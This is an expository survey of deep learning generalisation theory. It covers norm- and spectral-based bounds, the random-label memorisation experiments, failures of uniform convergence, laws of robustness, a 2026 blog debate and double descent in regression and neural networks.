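Here *B* is the length of the longest input, and *F*₁ to *F*_L limit the *Frobenius norm* of each layer, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The bound does not include the width or the number of weights, and it includes the depth directly only as a square root. Dividing the bound by the margin γ gives a limit on the error. The margin is needed because doubling every weight in a 20-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by about a million without changing any predictions.

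The bound is independent of size only if the product of the norms, divided by the margin, stays small as the network grows. If each layer's norm is 1, the product is 1 at any depth, but if each is 2, the product for 20 layers is about a million. Compensating for that takes about 10^12 times as much data, because *m* is under a square root.

The norms can also depend on width. A layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 units and random weights of typical size 0.03 has a Frobenius norm of about 32, but its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, is only about 2. A bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) therefore multiplies the spectral norms of the layers together, along with a measure of how far training has moved each layer from a reference point. Li, Lei and colleagues point out in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*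 that the product of spectral norms can still grow exponentially with depth, and that the measure of movement can add a factor of the square root of the width.

Li and Xu calculated the spectral measure, adjusted for margins, for seven networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The values ranged from 2 × 10^15 to 1.5 × 10^16, roughly a million times their VC figures for the same networks.

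### Testing the measures on trained networks

A measure that gives error limits far too large could still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images, while systematically varying settings such as width, depth and learning rate, and checked more than 40 measures against the generalisation gap. Many norm-based measures did poorly, and some ran in the wrong direction, with larger values for networks that generalised better. Measures of *sharpness*, which record how much the training error rises when the weights change slightly, were among the most successful.

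Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected that an average over many comparisons can hide failures. A measure that explains generalisation should predict whether it improves or worsens, whichever setting is varied. None of the measures they tested did better than chance by this worst-case standard.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) proves that a bound that depends only on the training set and the learned hypothesis cannot be close to the true error for every source and every learner in the overparameterised setting. The idea resembles the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a network fits its training set, which covers a tiny share of the possible inputs. In one source, the correct labels match the network's predictions everywhere. In another, they match on the training inputs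 and are coin tosses elsewhere. The bound is the same for both sources, but the true errors are 0 and about one half, so the bound is off by at least about a quarter for one or both of them.

A bound can still be accurate on the sources that people care about, but only if those sources have something in common that the measure reflects. The theorem also does not rule out bounds that use knowledge of the training procedure. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if a learner predicts well on a rich enough set of sources, no such bound can be accurate on all of them.

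### Distance from the starting weights

Training starts from random weights drawn before any data is used. These starting weights cannot contain information about the labels, so it makes sense to measure a network's size only by how far training moves the weights from their starting values.

*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) does this for networks with one hidden layer. It builds on the *path norm*, which multiplies the length of each hidden unit's incoming weight vector by the size of its outgoing weight and adds up the results. For 13,007 images scaled to length 1 and δ = 0.05, one older-style bound on the gap, with all its constants included, falls below 1 only if the path norm is below about 26, and below 0.1 only if it is about 0.6 or less.

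Lei and Xie replace each unit's incoming weights in this sum with the change in those weights during training. Suppose there are 10,000 hidden units, each with an outgoing weight of 0.01, and training changes the incoming weights of only one unit, by a distance of 1. The new path norm is 0.01, while the product of the Frobenius norms of the movement and the outgoing weights is 1. A second term in the bound covers what a network could do by keeping its starting hidden layer and adjusting only the outgoing weights. The main terms depend on the width only through a logarithm, provided that the usual scaling of the starting weights keeps the second term steady.

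The bound was tested on two two-class tasks, telling 1s from 7s in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The widest network had 262,144 hidden units and more than 200 million weights. The bound on the generalisation gap stayed below 1 in every case, while none of the older bounds calculated did. But a bound below 1 is a weak result when guessing gets half the answers right, and 1s and 7s are easy to tell apart. The theorem also covers only networks with a single hidden layer.

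For deeper networks, Li and colleagues consider only those that gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of adjusting weights, can reach near its starting point. Their upper bound on the expected loss is of order *L*⁶/(γ²*m*), ignoring logarithms, so it grows only as a power of the depth *L*. Here γ is the margin with which a simplified model, linear in the weights around their starting values, can separate the data. The theorem requires such a margin and a width of order *L*^16/γ^8. For ten layers, that means at least 10^16 units per layer, even with γ = 1 and without the logarithmic factors, so the theorem does not describe any real network.

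In *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive a limit on test error that does not depend on the network's width or depth, but only when there are no more training examples than input dimensions. For MNIST images, that means at most 784 examples. They construct a network that fits the training set, in which the first layer is a linear fit to the labels and every later layer copies its result, so the additional layers add no complexity. The limit depends on how close each test example is to a training example, and on MNIST it came within 22% of the actual error on average. Calculating it requires the test examples and their labels, so it can help explain an error but not predict how much data a learner will need.

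### The directions that features occupy

Li and Xu's measure depends on the *features* of a trained network, meaning the outputs of each layer for the training inputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights. If the features that enter it vary in only ten directions, though, the weights matter only through their effect on those directions. It takes about 10,000 numbers to say which ten directions they are and another 10,000 to say what the layer does with them, so about 20,000 numbers replace the million. Ignoring constants, logarithms and some scale factors, the generalisation gap is then at most of order

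√( Σ (*d*_l + *d*_(l−1)) · *r*_l / *m* ),

where the sum runs over the layers, *d*_l is the width of layer *l*, and *r*_l is the *effective dimension* of the features entering it, a count of directions that gives little or no weight to those with very little variation.

Each setting of the network weights gets its own limit, and all the limits hold at once. This resembles the description-length guarantee, except that Li and Xu use the total prior weight of all the hypotheses that make nearly the same predictions, instead of the prior weight that the designer gave to one exact hypothesis. Their guarantee therefore works for continuous network weights, where any single hypothesis would have a prior weight of zero.

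The theorem applies to fully connected networks, and its most general form depends on how features behave on new examples, which nobody can observe. The version that uses only the training set assumes that new examples produce features in much the same directions. Li and Xu leave it as an open problem to prove when this holds. They tested the measure on 13 networks, including six convolutional networks of increasing depth, which they trained on CIFAR-10:

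| Depth | Weights | Generalisation gap (points) | *WL* log *W* | Li and Xu's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 7.52 | 67 million | 8.8 million |
| 32 | 0.46 million | 6.95 | 193 million | 10.0 million |
| 44 | 0.66 million | 6.27 | 387 million | 6.3 million |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.37 | 651 million | 5.2 million |
| 74 | 1.14 million | 6.15 | 1.2 billion | 3.2 million |
| 110 | 1.72 million | 5.76 | 2.7 billion | 2.6 million |

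The VC figure rises fortyfold while the gap shrinks. Li and Xu's measure is an improvement because it mostly falls along with the gap. On the seven MNIST networks, however, the measure fell steadily as width increased, while the gap varied between 1.6 and 2.2 points with no clear trend. Thirteen networks that differ mainly in size are also a much easier test than the one Dziugaite and colleagues proposed.

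The numbers are still far too large to guarantee anything. For the deepest network, the square root of (2.6 million / 50,000) is about 7, but an error can't exceed 1. The measure would have to be about 166 to give the observed gap of 5.8 points. It is also unclear how much of the fall comes from learned features. The first layer of all six networks receives the same photographs, yet its effective dimension is 384 at depth 20 and 0 at depth 110. This fall must come from the scale factors, which depend on the weights of later layers, or from the resolution at which the measure counts directions.

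*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) also uses an effective dimension, but starts from *stability*, how little the learned function changes when one training example changes. Its effective dimension depends on how strongly each prediction responds to small changes in the trained weights, and on a term for the remaining training errors and the curvature of the model. In a linear model the curvature term disappears, leaving the classical effective dimension. This counts a direction as almost one parameter if the data vary strongly along it, and as almost none if the penalty on large weights outweighs that variation. The result assumes squared error, a penalty on large weights, and a solution that no small change of the weights can improve.

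A measure of a network's features can also be useful without limiting the generalisation gap. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) studied 52 networks from 13 families, all trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and found that an effective dimension of their features correlates with accuracy. This may help someone choose between trained networks, but a network can be more accurate because it fits the training set better, with no change in its generalisation gap.

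## Networks that memorise random labels yet predict well

Experimenters noticed in the 1990s that networks with far more weights than training examples often didn't overfit, although by most measures of size they should have. In 2016 an experiment with random labels showed that the most widely used measures can't explain why these networks don't overfit.

### Large networks before 2016

Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, tested networks on a task with a known perfect solution. They gave random weights to a network with 20 inputs and 10 hidden units, recorded its outputs on random inputs, and trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units to reproduce those outputs. Ten hidden units are enough for a perfect fit, but networks with 40 had the lowest average error on new examples, with both 2,000 and 20,000 training examples.

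Lawrence and colleagues also trained networks to recognise ten people from 50 photographs. The largest network had 18,210 weights, about 364 per photograph, and it had the lowest error on both the training photographs and 50 new ones. They thought the larger networks did better because they were easier to train. None of their networks reached the perfect fit on the artificial task, but the larger ones came closer on average. Lawrence and colleagues expected the advantage to disappear if training could find the perfect solution for the small networks.

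Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, trained networks on seven problems, with 100 to 1,000 training examples and up to 800 hidden units, or about 100,000 weights. Oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three problems, and by so little that it took many trials to confirm the difference. On one problem, the predictions of an 800-unit network during training came closest first to those of the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit one, then the best 50-unit one. If training stops early, the large network therefore behaves much like a small one. On another problem, a faster training method called conjugate gradient reached a lower training error than ordinary gradient descent but overfitted significantly.

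Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained their networks to the end and larger ones still predicted better. On MNIST's handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to fit every training image, yet the test error kept falling as they added more units, even when the weights outnumbered the images. To rule out the possibility that larger networks did better because they could express the correct rule better, they trained a network with only 4 hidden units on all the images and replaced every label with that network's prediction. Four hidden units could now express the correct rule exactly, but the test error still fell as networks grew past the size needed for a perfect fit, even after 5% of the images were given random labels. They concluded that training must limit some kind of complexity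 other than the number of units, perhaps the size of the weights.

### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs a random label from the ten classes, then trained networks on them with the same settings as for the true labels. No rule can predict such labels on new images better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time.

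The experiments used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. The experiments with true labels compared training with and without *regularisation*, meaning any technique that discourages complicated solutions. The convolutional networks used weight decay and random cropping, which trims each image differently in every pass through the data. The fully connected networks used only weight decay.

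| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, regularised | Test accuracy, not regularised | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% |

The networks memorised almost every random label, and training took only a few times longer than with the true ones. Zhang and colleagues also altered the images instead of the labels, by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffling each image differently, or replacing the pixels with random noise. The networks fitted all of these too. They fitted noise faster than random labels on real photographs, possibly because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do.

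When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%. So a network can memorise wrong labels and still learn something from the correct ones.

The table also shows that the number of weights explains little about how well a network generalises. Inception and the network with three hidden layers differ in size by about 5%. Without regularisation, both fitted the true training labels perfectly and could memorise random ones, but the generalisation gap was 14 percentage points for Inception and 48 for the other network.

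The larger test used ImageNet, with 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. With the true labels, it classified 77.84% of test images correctly with all regularisers on, 72.95% with altered copies of the images as the only regulariser, and 59.80% with none, while guessing gets 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. It isn't sufficient because three of the four CIFAR-10 networks still memorised random labels with weight decay on, though the fourth, AlexNet, failed to train. The case that it is unnecessary is weaker on ImageNet, because the unregularised network fitted 99.5% of the training images, leaving a gap of about 40 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 14 for the regularised one.

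### Two weights per example

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2*m* + *n* weights can fit any labels on any *m* distinct examples with *n* inputs each.

1. Choose *n* weights that combine the inputs of each example into a single number, so that no two examples get the same number. Almost any choice works.
2. Put the examples in order of this number and give each its own ReLU unit. Set the unit's bias so that it responds to its own example and all later ones, but outputs zero for all earlier ones.
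3. Choose the output weights in the same order. Only the first unit responds to the first example, so its output weight can produce the right label. The first two units respond to the second example, so the second output weight can correct whatever the first unit contributes there, and so on.

Suppose three examples are assigned the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the units start to respond at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are +1, −1 and +1. The output weights are then 2, −8 and 16. They grow in magnitude because each unit has to reverse the slope created by the earlier ones.

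For CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 input values each, 102,352 weights are enough to fit any labelling. The small Inception network has 16 times as many. The construction doesn't prove that gradient descent will find such a fit, but gradient descent did find one in the random-label experiment.

### Why the class bounds become vacuous

Rademacher complexity is the average score that the best hypothesis in a class gets against random labels, so the experiment comes close to measuring it directly. In a two-class version of the task, a network that fits every random label scores 1, the highest possible. Changing one random label changes the best score by at most 2/50,000, so different random labellings give nearly the same score. After one perfect fit, we can therefore be 95% confident that the Rademacher complexity is above 0.98, which makes the generalisation bound based on it vacuous.

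The VC dimension gives no useful guarantee either. If a class can produce at least half of all possible labellings of 50,000 inputs, then by the Sauer–Shelah lemma its VC dimension is at least about 25,000, which is too large for the VC bounds to guarantee anything with 50,000 examples.

Even the part of the class that training can reach is too complex for uniform convergence. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, call the size of this part the *effective capacity*, and a defender of the classical theory could argue that it is small. But Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if the reachable part were simple enough for uniform convergence, a network with a true error of 90% would also have a training error near 90%, whereas the training error on random labels was zero.

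The same problem affects *uniform stability*, which must hold for any data and labels. Its value doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't explain why the gap is 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

The experiment does not rule out complexity measures that depend on the trained network, such as description length, because these can differ between true and random labels. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, so under any code, most of these labellings take about 166,000 bits or more to reproduce. A network that memorises such a labelling needs a description at least that long, which makes the description-length guarantee vacuous with 50,000 examples, as it should be when the true error is 90%. A network trained on the true labels may have a much shorter description, and then the guarantee can be informative.

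### Kernel machines do the same

A *kernel machine* predicts the label of a new input from the input's similarity to each training example. With a standard measure of similarity, it can fit any labels on distinct examples exactly by solving *m* equations for its *m* weights, one per example. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST this way without regularisation and got a test error of 1.2%, or 0.6% after preprocessing the images to pick out features such as edges. Adding regularisation didn't improve either result. On CIFAR-10, the error was 46% from raw pixels and 17% from the outputs of an untrained convolutional network with random filters. Regularisation reduced the 17% to 15%.

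Among all the exact fits, this method returns the one whose weights have the smallest norm. But the norm doesn't reliably predict the test error. The preprocessing on MNIST raised the norm from 220 to 390 while halving the test error.

Sterkenburg and colleagues give a more general argument, drawing on work by Belkin and others on kernel machines. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even the best rule is wrong on a share *q* of new examples. A hypothesis that fits every training example has zero training error but a true error of at least *q*, so its generalisation gap is at least *q* however many examples it learns from. No valid bound on this gap can then shrink towards zero with more data, the way uniform convergence bounds do for a fixed class of finite capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that any valid bound on the gap is vacuous, but this is too strong if there is little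 noise. With *q* = 5%, a bound of 6% would still be useful. They also report Belkin's remark that the reasoning does not yet rule out bounds based on margins, which depend on the data.

### Fitting noisy labels smoothly takes more weights

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the steepest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. In the three-point example above, the output has a slope of 2, then −6, then 10, so the constant is 10. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels while keeping this constant small takes on the order of *m* × *n* weights, *n* times as many as fitting them without that constraint. They offer this as a partial explanation of why practitioners use such large networks.

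Their theorem needs several conditions, which *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) restates:

- The class has *p* real parameters, none larger than some fixed power of *m* and *n*, and small changes to them change the function only slightly. This excludes tricks like the one-parameter sine rule.
- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, or come from a mixture of sources that do. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant *L* stays within about *L*/√*n* of its average on nearly all inputs. Gaussian inputs have this property when scaled to a typical length of 1.
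- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of variance σ². The fitted function has an average squared training error of at most σ² − ε, so it must have fitted some of the noise.

Under these conditions, the union bound again shows that the Lipschitz constant *L* is at least of order ε√(*mn*/*p*). A smooth function is almost constant on such inputs, so it is unlikely to fit random labels. Up to constants, the probability that one fixed function matches the noise to degree ε is e^(−*mn*ε²/*L*²). Ignoring logarithms, a class with *p* parameters contains about e^*p* noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the noise, *p* must be at least of order *mn*ε²/*L*².

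For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, *m* × *n* is about 118 million, while the small Inception network has 1.65 million weights. But photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the true requirement is probably much smaller. The theorem also gives only a necessary number of weights, so having that many doesn't guarantee that training finds a smooth fit or that a smooth fit predicts well.

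The later paper *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* removes the isoperimetry requirement, and then the requirement on parameters. The factor *n* can't hold for every source, since inputs that all lie along one line have only one dimension, however many coordinates describe them. Peter's *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) allows inputs that stray further from their average than Gaussian ones do. When there are many more parameters than examples, Peter's bound on the Lipschitz constant is weaker, and for some of these sources the weakening is unavoidable. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound then requires only about *m*√*n* weights for a smooth fit, or about 2.4 million for the CIFAR-10 images instead of 118 million.

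### Bounds that grow as data are added

After 2016, many researchers turned to bounds that depend on the trained weights, such as the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how these bounds change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on 128 to 32,768 MNIST digits, and stopped each run once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

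The test error fell in proportion to 1/*m*^0.43, or roughly elevenfold over this range. But the distance that training moved the weights grew at least as fast as *m*^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to *m*. The bounds therefore rose like *m*^0.68, more than fortyfold, whereas a VC bound falls as data are added. These results came from updating the weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch.

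### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better norm, or any other way of narrowing the class, could fix such bounds. They constructed a case in which none of these changes works. The version below uses 1,000 training examples and the simplest form of their data.

1. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one *signal* input and a million *noise* inputs. The signal is 0.063 times the label. The noise inputs are Gaussian with an average of zero, and their squares add up to about 32.
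2. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent. This step sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weight becomes 63, and the noise weights become the sum of the 1,000 noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.
3. On a new example, the signal contributes 63 × 0.063 = 4 in favour of the correct label. The new noise has nothing to do with the stored noise, so it contributes a random number of typical size 1. The classifier errs on about 1 new example in 25,000.
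4. On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which adds another 32 in favour of the correct label.
5. Now reverse the sign of every noise input in the training set, but keep the signals and labels. The example's own noise now contributes −32, so the total is about 28 in favour of the *wrong* label. The classifier gets every example in this mirrored set wrong.

Because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, the mirrored set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a share δ of training sets, but these must be the same sets for every hypothesis. If δ is 1/4, these sets and their mirror images make up at most half of all training sets. In nearly all the remaining cases, the bound must hold on both a set and its mirror image, and the classifier learned from one has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the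 other. Any valid two-sided bound on the difference between true error and error on the sample must therefore be close to 1.

The uniform convergence bound is vacuous even if the class contains only the classifiers that training returns, and every one of them predicts almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues had shown that the reachable class is too complex when the labels may be random, but this result holds for a fixed source with clean labels.

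A real training run produced the same effect. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified them all. Its learned boundary lay between the spheres almost everywhere but bulged around each training point. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple overall but have many tiny irregularities near the training data.

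### Which bounds escape

A *one-sided* bound limits only how far the true error can rise above the training error. On the mirrored set, the network's error is high while its true error is low, so the result does not cover one-sided bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this but found no existing technique that uses this exception. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover a random choice among similar networks and are usually one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their example.

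We can also set the million noise weights to zero, which leaves a classifier with one weight and a small ordinary bound. This is a good guarantee for the trimmed classifier, but it does not explain why the original predicts well. The theorem also does not rule out guarantees for networks trained with explicit regularisation, or stability arguments that take the data into account.

### The 2026 exchange

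In 2026 the blogger LawrenceC revisited the 2016 experiment in a post titled *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. LawrenceC admits that the title exaggerates, and uses "deep learning theory" to mean the attempt to explain neural networks with bounds from statistical learning theory. LawrenceC also limits the claim to complexity measures that depend only on the hypothesis class and on properties of the training procedure that don't depend on the data.

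A large VC dimension rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible source, so a network may still predict well on a particular one. LawrenceC therefore goes too far in writing that, if the VC results were tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters should be able to do anything useful on new data.

Dmitry Vaintrob objected in the comments that the post treats theory as a single thing. Vaintrob compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when several partial theories each explained a little about the sun, and argued that VC dimension was just one failed idea among others. Newer theories cover infinitely wide networks and explain generalisation in their own ways. LawrenceC replied that physicists in the 1930s already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from, and that a closer parallel was Kelvin's estimate that the sun was about 20 million years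 old, which could not have been corrected without new physics. LawrenceC wanted more research on theory, but expected any successful theory to have a new central idea.

Days later, LawrenceC published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading more of the work on very wide networks, LawrenceC credited it with cumulative progress and experimentally confirmed predictions. Its clearest practical result is a method for choosing training settings on a small network and reusing them on a much larger one. But LawrenceC still considered the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning" for the older bounds, and saw no answer in the newer work to the puzzle they raised.

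One reader replied that *singular learning theory* already explains why these networks predict well. In this theory, many settings of the weights produce the same function, and simpler functions take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find them. Another commenter objected that the theory describes Bayesian learning, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they fit the data, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. The theory shows that learning with a very large model need not generalise badly, but not why networks trained by gradient descent generalise well.

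## Test error as models grow past an exact fit

The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained were far larger than an exact fit requires. To see how test error changes with size, researchers train models ranging from very small to very large on the same data and plot each model's error on new examples. In many experiments, the error falls, climbs to a peak at the size where a model can only just fit every training example, and then falls again, whereas the classical theory suggests a curve with a single low point.

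### Bias and variance

Suppose a learner predicts a number, such as a papaya's sweetness, and its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the measured value. If we drew many training sets of the same size and trained the learner on each, its predictions for one papaya would differ. Their *variance* is their average squared distance from their own average, and their *bias* is the distance from that average to the best possible prediction. The expected squared error is the squared bias, plus the variance, plus the noise in the papaya's measured sweetness, which no learner can predict.

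A small hypothesis class tends to have high bias because none of its rules comes close to the truth. Its variance is low because it has too few rules to fit chance patterns in one training set. As the class grows, bias falls and variance rises, so their sum forms a U-shaped curve. Textbooks use this curve to recommend a class near the bottom of the U and to warn that a model with zero training error will usually predict badly.

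Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, argued that the U-shaped curve of test error is only the left part of a longer curve, which they called *double descent*. The U ends at the *interpolation threshold*, the model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible. The effect was already known. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites papers from 1989 and 1990 in physics journals.

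### The peak in linear regression

For linear regression, the whole curve can be calculated exactly. The model predicts a label as a weighted sum of *p* features and is trained on *n* examples (written *m* above). Suppose the true labels are also a weighted sum of these features, plus noise with variance σ². The features are independent with variance 1, and the squares of the true weights add up to *r*².

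Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the training set. If *p* is smaller than *n*, only one set of weights achieves this. If *p* is larger, infinitely many sets fit every example exactly, and the learner needs a rule for choosing one. The *minimum-norm* rule chooses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent reaches the same solution if all the weights start at zero.

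Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the error of this learner when *n* and *p* are both large. With γ = *p*/*n*, it is

- σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1,
- *r*²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1.

This error is the expected squared distance from the noise-free label, so always predicting zero has an error of *r*². The table uses *n* = 100, σ² = 1 and *r*² = 5. Its last column gives the error of *ridge regression*, which penalises the squared weights, using the best penalty for each size.

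| Features | Error, minimum norm | Sum of squared learned weights | Error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 2.0 |
| 181 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

Below the threshold there is no bias, so the error is all variance. Setting 90 weights requires examples that vary in all 90 directions of the feature space. With only 100 examples, they will by chance hardly vary in some direction. In the worst direction, the examples' variance is about 0.003 instead of 1. The learner divides by this small number to find the weight along that direction, which greatly magnifies any noise in the labels.

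Beyond the threshold, variance falls again because the extra features let the learner fit the noise with many tiny weights instead of a few large ones. With a single training example, the minimum-norm weights are the example's features multiplied by its label and divided by the sum of the squared features, which is about *p*, the number of features. An error of 1 in the label therefore adds an error to the weights whose squares sum to about 1/*p*. With 10 features, the noise adds roughly a tenth of its variance to the test error, and with 1,000 features about a thousandth.

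Bias, however, grows with *p*. The learned weights can only be a combination of the *n* training inputs, so on average they capture a share *n*/*p* of *r*², which is a tenth at 1,000 features. Among models past the threshold, the error is therefore lowest at about 181 features, where it is 3.5, far higher than the 1.0 at 50 features. Models past the threshold with fewer than 125 features do worse than always predicting zero. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal (*r*² ≤ σ²), all models past the threshold do worse than predicting zero.

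### When the larger model wins

That example unfairly favours small models, because the formula assumes that a model of any size has access to the whole signal. A ten-feature model that contains all the relevant features has an error of only 0.1. Hastie and colleagues therefore also studied data in which extra features add information.

In one version, the label depends on many features, but the model uses only the first *p*. The omitted features act as extra noise. Suppose the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + γ), so that half is missing at *p* = *n*. With the same *n*, σ² and *r*² as before, no model with fewer than 100 features beats always predicting zero, which has an error of 5. The best model has about 550 features and an error of 4.6. The second fall in test error now goes lower than the first, but the gain is small.

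The gain is much larger if the data have a simple hidden structure. Suppose the label depends on 20 hidden variables, such as a papaya's ripeness and water content, and each feature is a noisy measurement of some mixture of them. If half of each feature's variance is noise, the formulas of Hastie and colleagues give an error of at least 3.3 for every model with 20 to 99 features. The error is 0.57 for 1,000 features and 0.38 for 10,000, because each new feature measures the same 20 variables again and the noise averages out. Whether a model past the threshold can beat all the smaller ones therefore depends on the data, particularly on whether the label depends mainly on a few directions in which the features vary strongly.

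The peak also depends on the training procedure. With the best ridge penalty (last column of the table), the error at 110 features is 2.0 instead of 10.5, and the curve has no peak. Hastie and colleagues proved that this penalty always gives a lower test error than the minimum-norm solution when the features are independent and equally strong, and that cross-validation finds it when *n* is large. But in the example with hidden variables, the best penalty shrinks to zero for very large models, so an exact fit is best.

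### Random features, networks and forests

Belkin and colleagues found the same curve on real data. Their simplest models, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, apply thousands of random waves to the pixels of an image and learn only how to weight the results. This is linear regression on random features, so the designer can add features one at a time.

As the number of features grew, the test error fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, one per training image, where the classifier did no better than guessing. With more features, the error fell below its earlier minimum, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features, which is a kernel machine. The norm of the learned weights also peaked at 10,000 features and then fell. Belkin and colleagues got similar curves on photographs, speech recordings and newsgroup posts.

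One proposed explanation for the second fall in test error is that larger models can fit the data exactly with a smaller norm, which gives a smoother function. A larger class contains more functions that fit the data exactly, so the smoothest of them can be smoother. In one illustration, models built from random ReLU units fitted ten data points with a single input variable exactly. With 40 units, the norm of the weights (adjusted for the number of units) was about 695 and the curve swung wildly between the points. With 4,000 units, the norm was about 159 and the curve looked smooth. For this to lower test error, the training method must produce a solution with a small norm, and smooth functions must suit the data.

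Belkin and colleagues trained every weight in networks with one hidden layer, using 4,000 MNIST digits. Each network had to match ten outputs per digit, one for each class, so they expected the threshold for an exact fit at 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units. Test error peaked there. Below the threshold, training tended to get stuck in poor solutions, so they started each network from the weights of the next smaller one. When they started every network from random weights, the results were noisier but the peak was still visible.

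ImageNet has about a million photographs in a thousand classes, so by the same count a network would need about a billion weights to fit it. Belkin and colleagues conclude that many ImageNet networks are on the classical side of the threshold. But that count is for matching all thousand outputs exactly, and getting the label right takes far fewer weights, as Zhang and colleagues found when they trained Inception without regularisation.

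Belkin and colleagues also suggest why the peak went unnoticed for so long. Classical statistics usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Richer methods nearly always came with regularisation, which flattens the peak. For neural networks the peak is narrow, so someone who tries only a few model sizes can miss it. Practitioners also usually stop training as soon as the error on held-out data stops falling, which can hide the peak.

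### Longer training and more data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the same effect in the deep networks that practitioners use. In one experiment, they trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels replaced by wrong ones. They varied the width up to that of the standard network and trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data. The test error again fell, rose, then fell as the width grew. They saw the same pattern in other convolutional networks and in transformers, the type of network behind language models, as long as they used no early stopping or other regularisation.

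The test error of a single large network could also fall, rise and fall again as training went on. Nakkiran and colleagues connect the two findings through *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples from a given source that a training procedure can fit, on average, with a training error close to zero. Widening the network or training it for longer raises this number. They conjecture that any change that raises it lowers the test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of examples *n*, but may help or hurt when it is close to *n*.

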